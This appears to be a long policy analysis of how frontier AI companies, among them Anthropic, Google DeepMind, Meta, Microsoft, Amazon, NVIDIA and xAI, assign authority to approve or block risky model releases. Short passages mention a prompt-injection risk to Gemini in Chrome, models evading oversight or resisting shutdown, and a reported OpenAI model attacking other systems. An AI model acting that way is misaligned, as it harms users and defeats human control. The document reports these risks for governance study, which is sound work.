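The right to request a review is probably the most useful of the three, because it gives the trustees expertise they lack. Reviewers must understand tests for dangerous capabilities, particularly how those tests can mislead. Together they see every section of the report, though Anthropic may divide the sections among several organisations. It may withhold material only when the law requires it or when it must do so to protect its legal rights. The reviewers assess whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning sound, and recommend further ways to reduce the risk.

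The trustees might still get the review too late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the RSO have already approved the report by then. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish external reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, but does not yet promise to. A review can also be private, so outsiders may never learn that the trustees asked for one.

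The briefings cover model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, which is broad enough to alert the trustees to a problem well before a release. But Anthropic promises only that the briefings will be "regular", which might mean only once a year. The trust is also not on the list of those told about breaches of the policy. Its directors could pass the information on, but the RSP does not require them to.

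All of these rights depend on the RSP, which the board can amend after consulting the trust and does not need its consent to change. If the directors voted to abolish the trust's veto, the trustees could object and then try to replace the directors who voted for it. The trustees' power to elect the board therefore makes their powers under the RSP hard to take away.

### When rivals' models justify going ahead

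Before 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

This reasoning can include what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, which argues that its models add relatively little to the danger because other companies' models unavoidably pose risks too. The argument is sometimes sound, but every developer can make it. If each company releases a dangerous model because the others have done so, each release adds little risk but the total remains high. Anthropic therefore requires the board and the trust, not just the chief executive and the RSO, to approve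 the Risk Report explicitly if such an analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward".

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon, and its experts are not confident that the filters will hold. Two competitors already sell similar models with weaker filters. Anthropic's leaders conclude that keeping their model off the market would barely reduce the danger, and that selling it would pay for safety research. Because their argument rests mainly on what competitors are doing, both the board and the trust would have to approve the report. The RSP does not spell out what happens if either refuses, but the natural reading is that the company could not release the model.

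Suppose the experts think the filters are fairly good, and the report mentions competitors as a further reason not to worry. The analysis of competitors then plays a part in the decision, but perhaps not a major one. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the chief executive and the RSO can still approve the report without the board or the trust.

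A lot therefore depends on who decides whether the argument played a "major" role, and Anthropic does not assign that decision to anyone. The RSO interprets the policy, and the chief executive and the RSO approve Risk Reports, so in practice the decision probably falls to the two people whose authority the rule limits. They could avoid a vote by giving the filters more weight in the written argument than they had in the actual decision.

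The board and the trust could protest afterwards, and the trustees could also request an external review. Anthropic lets the trustees decide for themselves that a public report is "significantly redacted", but it gives them no right to declare that the rule applies. If it did, they could claim a vote whenever they thought one was due.

The rule is also weak on timing, because it requires approval only of "the Risk Report", while a much more capable model released between Risk Reports needs only a separate analysis. Read literally, the rule would let Anthropic release such a model based on the competitors argument and ask the trust to approve the reasoning months later. Anthropic probably did not intend this, and the reference to a decision to "move forward" suggests that approval should come first.

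Anthropic also can't use the argument when it has a clear lead. If it has or is about to develop a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The marginal-risk rule matters more in a close race, which seems much more likely. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a warning that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and that it will not slow down alone. Anthropic's decision in November to hold back its newest model for six weeks is evidence that it will slow down alone, at least for short delays.

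Anthropic is not known to have used the marginal-risk rule. The introduction to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, describes careful developers falling behind reckless ones as a situation that "has not yet arisen". This suggests that Anthropic had not needed the rule by then, but the introduction does not directly state that the trust had never voted on a Risk Report. The company does not promise to announce such a vote. The extra analysis of competitors would give outside readers only a partial clue that a vote had taken place, because Anthropic can be required to provide them with that analysis even when a trust vote is not required.

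## Review councils and launch forums at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the division of Google that builds the Gemini models, has had at least five review bodies with overlapping names and duties. Google says one of them, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases. But the division's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) assigns the main safety decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function", so outsiders cannot tell whether the forum or another group makes that decision.

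### Five bodies

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025) describes two councils inside Google DeepMind. The AGI Safety Council studies the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and recommends safety measures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and a co-author of the post, led it at the time. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams doing the work. Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility, co-chaired it.

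Ten months later, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) listed different bodies. The Launch Review forum approves model releases, while other reviewers handle the many applications Google builds on those models. The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include safety and security, scientific "moonshots", international standards and spreading the benefits of AI.

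| Body | Known members | Stated role | Last described |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Recommends safety measures | April 2025 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Evaluates projects and advises teams | April 2025 |
| Google Trust & Compliance Council | None | May approve the response to a safety warning | February 2025 |
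| Launch Review forum | None | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google managers and Alphabet directors, unnamed | Makes recommendations on long-term issues | February 2026 |

A scientist led the AGI Safety Council inside Google DeepMind, while the AGI Futures Council involves directors of the parent company and has a much broader agenda. Google has not said whether one replaced the other. Its 2026 list of governance forums omits the AGI Safety Council and the RSC, but they may still exist, since the list covers launches and board-level advice rather than reviews of research.

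The information about the chairs is therefore more than a year old, and no later Google document confirms it. Google has not said who chairs the Launch Review forum. This gap matters more because the forum is the only one of the five bodies with a stated power to approve releases. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described Tom Lue as Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, but did not connect him with any of these bodies.

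### Who decides, in four versions of the framework

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It also sets an "alert threshold" a little below each CCL to warn staff that a model may soon reach that level. Each version of its safety framework requires a response to the warning and safeguards before release, but the versions differ on who must agree to them.

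In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) did not assign any decision to a specific person or body. It wrote that "we" would formulate a response plan and, if the safeguards were not ready, would put deployment or development on hold or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure the model did not cross the threshold unprotected.

Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. These could include the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework.

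Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, drops all three names, along with the section on governance and the AGI Safety Council's periodic review. Version 3.1 (2026) has a new governance section but no names.

| Version | Who approves the response to a warning | Who clears a model that has crossed a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "We" formulate the plan | Not stated |
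| 2.0 (February 2025) | Bodies such as the three councils | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Not stated | The "appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Not stated | The "appropriate governance function" |

Even version 2.0 used "such as" and "and/or" when listing the councils, so Google DeepMind could send a response plan to one of them, all three or some other body. Two months later, Dragan and colleagues described the AGI Safety Council and the RSC as giving advice. This may be consistent with version 2.0, because a council could approve response plans and only advise on everything else. But approving a response plan is different from approving a release, and Google DeepMind never stated that either council could block a release.

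The later versions require approval for more decisions but disclose less about who gives it. Version 2.0 required a governance body's approval only before a model became generally available. Version 3.0 extended this requirement to every external deployment and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, to large-scale internal use. Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers uses such as building internal security systems or automating AI research. Even a small team's use of a model could now need approval if the work is dangerous enough.

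The framework also became less explicit about pausing development. Under version 1.0, the company "would" pause or take other steps if safeguards were not ready. Under version 2.0, a response plan "may" include a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention one. A model past a threshold still needs approval before release to outside users, but further development requires only adequate security for the model's weights. No body has a stated power to halt a training run.

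In the three-sentence governance section of version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels", and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". Readers can learn from this only that reviews happen and that disputes reach someone senior.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI, calls the section thin. It points out that Google DeepMind does not identify who makes each decision or who could stop a deployment, and does not describe how staff escalate concerns or settle disputes between teams. The critique is otherwise fairly positive. It supports the new Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for "significant" rather than "severe" harm, because they prompt the company to assess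 and reduce risks earlier.

The framework is just as vague about how it can be amended. Google DeepMind promises to review it at least once a year and to have the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review any updated version, but does not specify who approves the new text. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 as the latest.

### From a warning to a launch

For example, a new Gemini model might do well enough in cybersecurity tests to cross the alert threshold. The CCL itself is the point at which a model would help attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. Under version 3.1, the new model would go through roughly these steps before the public could use it.

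1. **Testing.** Google must assess a new frontier model before its first external release. It assesses a later version again only if the model has improved materially and "we believe" the improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Nobody in particular has the job of forming that belief.
2. **Judging the results.** Staff work out how close the model is to the CCL, with internal and external experts "as needed". Google does not specify who makes the final judgment that the model has or has not reached it.
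3. **Planning a response.** Most plans consist of safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Under version 2.0 a governance body had to approve the plan, and under version 3.1 there is no stated approver.
4. **Building the case.** Staff develop safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached the CCL, they add a safety case. They may take into account how widely Google will release the model and whether a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards. Google does not require the people who review this work to be independent of those who wrote it.
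5. **Accepting the risk.** The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is approval power, because Google may not deploy the model externally until the function agrees. Its members, its voting rules and anyone who might overrule it are all unknown.
6. **Approving the release.** According to the *Progress Report*, the Launch Review forum approves the model. It may be the same body as in step 5, or it may rely on that body's decision.
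7. **Putting the model into products.** Applications that use the model go through further reviews of their own.

The second step probably matters most. If Google concludes that the model has not reached any threshold, it automatically deems the risk acceptable "for further development and deployment", so the governance function has nothing to decide. The Launch Review forum would presumably still have to approve the release, but colleagues would already have classed the model as safe in this respect.

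Google may also skip the full assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. This is sensible when the testers are there to find dangerous abilities, but it means an unidentified body can let outsiders use a model before the company has finished measuring what the model can do.

A model whose main danger is that people might misuse it for cyberattacks needs the function's approval only for external deployment, so Google's own staff could use it without that approval. That would be a serious gap if the model itself might attack other systems, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026. Another Google rule might cover such a case. Once a model is capable enough of understanding its situation and evading basic oversight, Google must periodically assess the danger that it will undermine human control, including in high-risk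 internal uses. Google does not identify who decides whether a model has reached that level or whether a use is "high-risk".

### Who approved Gemini 3?

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, two months after version 3.0 of the framework took effect. Its *Progress Report* presents the model as a case study in responsible development and says it went through more comprehensive safety evaluations than any earlier Google model, including tests for cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. Google also published a separate report on how the model compared with the CCLs and "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy".

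In the case study, Google names no decision-maker other than "we". One page earlier, Google says that the Launch Review forum approves model releases, so the forum presumably approved this one. But Google does not credit the forum with the decision or mention any objection or any condition that the forum set. Google also does not say who acted as the "appropriate governance function", if the model's test results called for one.

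Google names the outside participants: the UK AI Security Institute, which had early access to the model, and Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, which carried out independent assessments. Their involvement makes the test results more credible, but it does little to show who weighed those results. An outside tester can measure how well a model writes malicious code without knowing who will decide whether that is acceptable.

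Outsiders cannot tell from a delayed release alone whether the Launch Review forum refused its consent. In *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, Cai reported on 5 August 2026 that Google had not yet released the flagship version of its latest Gemini model, which it had planned to launch in June. A refusal by the forum could have caused this delay, but so could poor model performance or late engineering work. Cai reported investors' worries that Google was falling behind its rivals, and did not link the delay to safety.

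### Alphabet's board

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose directors have many other things to oversee. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists five standing board committees: audit; risk and compliance; compensation; nominating and governance; and executive. None is an AI safety committee, and Google DeepMind does not mention any of them in the FSF. OpenAI's board, by contrast, has a committee that can delay a model's release.

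The closest equivalent is the Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025. It oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and a dangerous model could easily pose all four. But nothing in the proxy statement requires the committee to see a safety case or gives it a vote on a release.

Some investors wanted Alphabet to assign oversight of AI more clearly. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces a shareholder proposal for this. Its sponsors complained that in October 2025, as its spending on AI was rising sharply, Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters, which had included them since 2020. They argued that this left a gap in accountability.

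The board recommended voting against the proposal. It argued that the whole board is ultimately responsible for AI risk, that the committees already provide "multi-layered oversight", and that the directors have enough technical depth to manage without a "prescriptive" rule. The last point has some substance, since the board's chair, John Hennessy, is a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and another director, Frances Arnold, is a professor of chemical engineering and biochemistry.

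According to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, the board's reply was the first time since the committees changed that Alphabet had clarified who oversees AI: the full board and the audit, risk and compliance, and compensation committees. The clarification helps, but with four groups of directors sharing the job, a director who worries about a particular model has no obvious place to raise the concern.

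The proposal failed in June with less than 4% support. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about 53% of the votes and could have defeated it by themselves, but with so little support it would have failed without them too. Their majority matters more for the board's membership, which they can decide if they vote together.

Alphabet's board and its committees may hire outside advisers at the company's expense without management's consent, so a committee could pay an independent laboratory to check the evidence behind a safety case. Directors have no duty to do this, and they would first need to know that the case was in doubt.

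The AGI Futures Council might give them that knowledge, because directors and senior managers meet there to discuss AGI. Its value as a check depends on which directors attend. Seven of the ten people the board nominated in April 2026 counted as independent. The others were Page, Brin and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. If the directors on the council all come from those three, it has no independent member.

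### A laboratory that supplies the parent's products

Gemini models run in Google's search engine, Chrome browser and cloud services. If the Launch Review forum holds back a model, it may also hold back products that other divisions have promised to customers. The forum's members would then face pressure from colleagues across Google as well as from their own researchers.

This pressure may have grown in August 2026. Cai reported that Demis Hassabis, who had run the laboratory since co-founding it in 2010, was giving up its day-to-day management to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer and Alphabet's chief AI architect, took over. A source told Cai that Google Cloud's leaders welcomed the change and that people expected Gemini to become more product-oriented.

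None of this is evidence that the head of Google DeepMind has weakened a safety review, but Google has never explained how the forum relates to him. If he can overrule it, the executive responsible for getting Gemini into products also makes the final decision on whether it is ready. Otherwise, the forum is considerably more powerful than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the chief executive may reject.

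Belonging to a large company also has advantages. Alphabet earns most of its money from established businesses, so it can absorb the delay of a model more easily than a company that sells little else. Google DeepMind can use Google's security systems and its legal and compliance staff, while a start-up would have to build or hire its own. Whether these advantages outweigh the commercial pressure probably depends on how much a launch matters to the rest of the company, and the launch of a flagship Gemini model matters a great deal.

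### Does layered review catch more?

In response to concerns about any single body, Google says it takes a "multi-layered" approach in which research, policies, testing, safeguards, launch reviews and monitoring after release each give it a chance to find a problem. Google reports that one of its adversarial testing teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, images, audio, video and AI agents.

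The best argument for this approach is that one model can create different dangers in different products. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, for example, the model could encounter a web page with hidden instructions to act against the user. Google added a second AI model to veto actions that don't match what the user wants, limited which sites' data Gemini could use, and required a person to confirm purchases and social media posts. A committee that looked only at the underlying model might not have thought of these safeguards, because the danger arises from using the model in a browser.

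Multiple reviews catch more flaws when they fail for different reasons. If three independent reviews each have an even chance of spotting a flaw, one flaw in eight gets past all three, but half get past if the reviews all rely on the same test report and so succeed or fail together. Google's reviews are probably somewhere in between. The people who check a Chrome feature have little reason to repeat Google DeepMind's tests for biological weapons risks, so a mistake in those tests could pass through every later review. Reviewers may also be less careful when they know that others will check the work after them.

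The effect of adding reviewers also depends on what each layer of review is allowed to do. If any reviewer can stop a launch, adding reviewers makes a dangerous release less likely but causes more delays. If reviewers can only report to a more senior body, adding them gives that body more information but doesn't change who decides. Google's mention of "escalation procedures" suggests the second arrangement, at least for disputes. In that case, a safety reviewer's objection would go to more senior people, who may know more about the model as a whole but are also likely to be responsible for the product schedule.

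## Executives and committees at the other signatories

Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, seventeen organisations signed the Seoul commitments, and nine of them have published a frontier safety framework. At Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, executives decide whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release. NVIDIA and G42 have committees, Naver leaves the final decision to its board of directors, and xAI does not say who decides.

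### Meta: two executives, one of whom supervises the other

In the first version of its framework, published in February 2025, Meta described a "centralized review process" involving senior decision-makers but did not give their job titles. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, assigns the main decisions to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk (the "risk director" below).

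Meta's Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and joined Meta in June 2025. According to his profile on Meta's website, he also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. He therefore decides whether models from his own laboratory are safe to release.

Meta staff first test a new model's hacking ability with simple exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine. If the model solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and will not deploy it until staff have finished harder tests. In one of these, the model has to get through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

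Wang and the risk director then rate the model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. If the rating is high, Meta must tighten access to the model's weights and may deploy the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. Research or product teams review the remaining risk, and reviewers from other disciplines join them "as needed". Finally, Wang or the risk director asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the release.

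Meta describes its board of directors as overseeing "product and regulatory compliance", and its framework does not require anyone to tell the board that a model has reached a threshold. An internal governance team periodically reviews Meta's risk management, but it has no stated vote on whether to release a model.

Under one passage in Meta's framework, either the risk director or the Chief AI Officer may approve a model alone, but another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The second is probably closer to practice, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the risk director and could presumably approve a model even if the risk director asked for more testing. Both executives must assign the rating, and Meta has no rule for resolving disagreements about it. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap, but it doesn't state that the Responsible Scaling Officer works under the other decision-maker.

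Meta's Chief AI Officer and risk director also confirm changes to the framework, so they set the thresholds they apply. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches, anonymously if they wish. All reports will go to the internal governance team and both executives, with no stated exception for complaints about either executive.

Some of Meta's criteria are numerical, which slightly limits the executives' discretion. As an example for biological risks, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods to bypass its safeguards. The second threshold is low, since a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of those attacks and still pass.

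Meta called the new version of its framework "more rigorous" when announcing it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In some ways it is. The framework now identifies who is responsible, requires the Chief AI Officer to give the risk director enough staff, money and computing power, and covers the risk of losing control of a model. A model also now only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario to receive a high rating, whereas previously it had to "uniquely enable" one.

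A critical rating has less effect than it did in 2025, when the prescribed response was "Stop". The response is now "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may go ahead at any rating once it has validated sufficient safeguards. For critical models, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That qualification does not apply to models rated high, so Meta has more room to weigh the cost of security when the danger is greater. This may be a drafting error, but Wang and the risk director would decide how to interpret it.

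Meta has applied the framework to at least one release. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI". The laboratory's own safety staff and Meta's AI security team wrote the report. Meta promises that such reports will describe the internal processes behind a recommendation to deploy a model, but it does not promise to disclose who gave the final approval or whether anyone objected.

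### Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, "or their delegates". Staff send them the test results and a recommendation to deploy, which must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely.

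The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. This duty is useful because a low score can mean that the testers didn't try very hard, which an executive who reads only the scores would miss. Microsoft doesn't specify which officers decide, how many must agree or how junior a delegate can be, so the framework would allow an officer to hand the decision to someone who reports to the head of the product.

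Microsoft examines a model closely for dangerous capabilities only if it does well on general tests of reasoning, software engineering and similar abilities. The company runs these early tests several times during development and at least every six months afterwards. If a model's results don't lead to the closer examination, the officers have no threshold finding to consider.

Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. That goes further than Google's current framework, which does not mention a pause, but Microsoft does not say who would order one. It expressly gives one decision, whether to bring in outside testers, to experts who are independent of the model's developers.

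Microsoft's board has a general role in the framework, which is subject to the company's ordinary corporate procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before the company adopts them, which is a weaker power than approving them.

Microsoft first published its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later, partly to match new laws. The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers Microsoft tracks, but the company is still working out how to test for them and has set no thresholds for either. If a test suggested that a model might resist being shut down, staff would have no agreed threshold for rating the risk as high.

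Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, is more specific about who must be told of a finding. The team that tests a model must report any result beyond a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and later reviews tests of them as part of a "go/no-go decision".

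Amazon does not make clear whether the people who receive the report also make the release decision. If they do, the decision-makers would include the senior vice-president, who has an obvious interest in releasing the model, and the security chief and the lawyer, who have less of one. On paper, that would be a better balance than at Meta, where the head of the laboratory can approve a release himself. Amazon gives its board of directors no role in the process.

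Amazon's framework requires the company to secure any model that crosses a threshold and bars its release without safeguards. It does not prohibit further training, and it does not clearly restrict use by Amazon's own staff. The gap on internal use is strange because one of the framework's three thresholds is the ability to fully automate AI research, and a model with that ability could be very dangerous without ever leaving the company. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year but does not appear to have published a later version.

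Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, has the simplest arrangement. According to METR, its chief executive delegates the final say on safety to its chief scientist, so everyone at the company knows whose approval a model needs. But the chief executive could presumably take that authority back, and a chief scientist is usually close to the research that produces the models.

### Committees at NVIDIA, G42 and Naver

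NVIDIA scores each of its AI products on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest score determines which of five categories the product falls into (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*).

| Category | Examples | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Stock monitoring in shops; text generation | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Health care, robotics, transport | Engineers document safeguards and test results, with periodic reviews |
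| 4 | Defence; agents that a person oversees | The head of the business unit approves |
| 5 | Frontier models; agents that act without the user's approval | An independent committee approves |

The committee for category 5, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, has approval power. A team cannot avoid the committee by adding ordinary safeguards, because these do not change the category. For example, a self-driving car's vision system stays in category 3 even if it never makes a mistake.

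If a design falls into category 5, staff list the ways it could cause harm and score each from 1 to 64, based on how likely, severe and hard to detect the harm is. They add safeguards, recalculate the scores and complete a detailed assessment for the committee. The public account by Simkin and colleagues does not explain who appoints the committee, what makes it independent, which scores should lead it to refuse, or whether executives may overrule it.

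The scoring system may also have rarely been used on frontier models. In the paper's sample assessment, safeguards reduce the disinformation risk score from 49 to 5, but the published formula cannot produce 49. The sample is only a template, so the mistake is harmless in itself, but it suggests that nobody had worked through the example.

A team can still avoid the committee by narrowing the product. If staff test a category 5 model under well-defined conditions and then technically restrict it to those conditions, it can drop to category 4, and the head of the business unit approves it instead. This is reasonable in principle, since a model with one use is easier to test than one with thousands. But the head of the business unit probably wants to sell the model, and NVIDIA does not say who checks that the restriction is tight enough.

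In the rules, which apply from August 2025, NVIDIA says it is not developing any frontier models, which it defines as models more capable than the most advanced in existence. By that definition, a company slightly behind the leaders never has a frontier model. The committee should still see some products, because category 5 includes agents that act without asking the user.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, set up a Frontier AI Governance Board in February 2025, which is an internal committee, not a board of directors. G42's framework lists only the members' posts, but its press release also gave their names. The members are Martin Edelman, the general counsel; Adele O'Herlihy, who runs responsible AI work; Alexander Trafton, who is in charge of technology risk; and Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer.

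Jackson leads the group, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). Judging by their titles, none of the four builds or sells models, so they should find it easier than Wang at Meta to object to a launch. However, all four are employees, and O'Herlihy may well report to Jackson, in which case the two are not independent of each other.

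G42 says the group oversees matters such as model compliance and safety protocols. That could include refusing a release, or it could mean checking that others followed the procedure. G42 also promises to publish a transparency report every year. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025) covers the framework alongside the company's other AI policies.

Under the framework that Naver, a South Korean internet company, published in June 2024, the board of directors or its risk management committee makes the final decision on risks. Staff from different teams first discuss risks at the company's Future AI Center, and a risk management working group chooses which ones to raise with the board.

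Naver's directors formally have more power over a risky model than the directors of Meta, Microsoft or Amazon. The weak point is the working group, which decides whether a test result is serious enough to pass on. If it decides that a result isn't, the directors have nothing to decide and may never learn that the question came up.

Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, has a 2024 policy that requires engineers to tell both the company's leaders and its board immediately if they find that a model has passed a performance threshold. This gives the directors a chance to step in, but the notice requirement alone does not oblige the company to get their approval for what it does next.

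### xAI: "risk owners" with no stated powers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published four versions of its framework in less than a year and a half. It released a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version by 10 May. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported that the company missed that date, and that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development".

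The final version, called the Risk Management Framework, followed on 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025). On 31 December, xAI (2025) replaced it with a Frontier AI Framework written to comply with a new California law. The current text took effect on 30 June 2026. In both 2025 versions, xAI said it would outline quantitative thresholds. In the current text, xAI (2026) refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no figures for either.

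xAI's current framework gives a safety role only to "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for serious incidents or imminent threats. It doesn't say who they are, how many there are, whom they report to or what they may do if a colleague ignores them. They appear in the section on reporting incidents but not in the section on whether to release a model.

If tests suggested that a new Grok model would be a real help to someone planning a cyberattack, xAI would look at other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to misuse the model, and form an "overall judgment" about whether the model had reached a threshold. It would then estimate the remaining risk and add a safety margin. xAI promises to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable".

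xAI does not say who makes this determination. It could be a risk owner, the chief executive or the engineers who trained the model. If the risk is too high, the company may limit the model's full abilities to trusted partners or repeat the assessment, but it does not say who chooses either.

xAI's framework also doesn't say whether a risk owner can act alone after release. If a risk owner noticed that attackers were using Grok, the framework says only that "we" may block their accounts or temporarily shut down the whole system. A risk owner who could do this alone would have one of the strongest powers at any of these companies, but one who needed someone else's permission would have only advisory power.

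In its one-paragraph governance section, xAI says it has internal structures designed to meet legal requirements, along with continuing legal and compliance reviews. It does not mention its board of directors.

xAI's rule about acceptable risk is fairly strict in one respect. It applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it covers situations that Amazon's framework leaves out. The difficulty is that nobody outside xAI can tell whose job it is to enforce the rule.

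The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked xAI seventh, down from fourth, and gave it a failing grade. It ranked Meta fourth, up from sixth. The index covers much more than governance, so the changes in rank don't show that Meta's two executives are a better check than xAI's risk owners.

### The nine frameworks side by side

| Company | Body or role | Highest stated power | Board of directors | Date of text |
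|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk | Approval | General oversight of compliance | April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Approval | General oversight | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Approval | None stated | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Chief scientist, for the chief executive | Approval | No known role | Early 2025 |
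| NVIDIA | Independent committee | Approval, for the highest-risk category | None stated | Applies from August 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board | Oversight, which may or may not include approval | No known role | February 2025 |
| Naver | Working group, then the board | Approval, by the board | Makes the final decision | June 2024 |
| Magic | Engineers, who report to leaders and the board | Right to be informed | Hears of threshold results immediately | 2024 |
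| xAI | Unnamed "risk owners" | None stated | None stated | June 2026 |

Most of these companies could improve their arrangements by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every element they assessed. For risk governance, that score was 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap in the four areas they examined. They suggest that companies can take governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risks do not exist yet. Companies therefore have less excuse for vague governance sections than for vague thresholds.

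### Signatories without a framework

Eight signatories still lacked a full framework in December 2025: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Few companies that missed the February 2025 deadline seem to have caught up. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, including xAI's draft, and the December edition of its comparison covered the same twelve companies.

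Mistral's lack of a published framework is the most surprising, since it is the leading AI company in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most places. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last for safety in July 2026. Mistral and the others may still have people who review dangerous models, but without a published framework, outsiders do not know whom to ask about a release or what that person was supposed to do.

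## Who can say no, and who can remove them: the bodies compared

No internal safety body at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind is known to combine a clear right to stop a model, members whom management cannot replace, and its own source of information about what the model can do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) probably comes closest. It can halt a release, and its chair has no seat on the company's board, but it depends on the company for most of its information.

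### The bodies side by side

"Not stated" in the table means that the company has not published the answer.

| Body | Highest stated power | Who can overrule it | Who appoints and removes members | Jobs or shares in the company | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Approval, jointly with the chief executive | Not stated if the two disagree | Not stated | A job, and presumably shares | Some high-risk models |
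| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Advice on releases | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive or a designee, for one-year terms | Jobs; shares not stated | Major internal agents |
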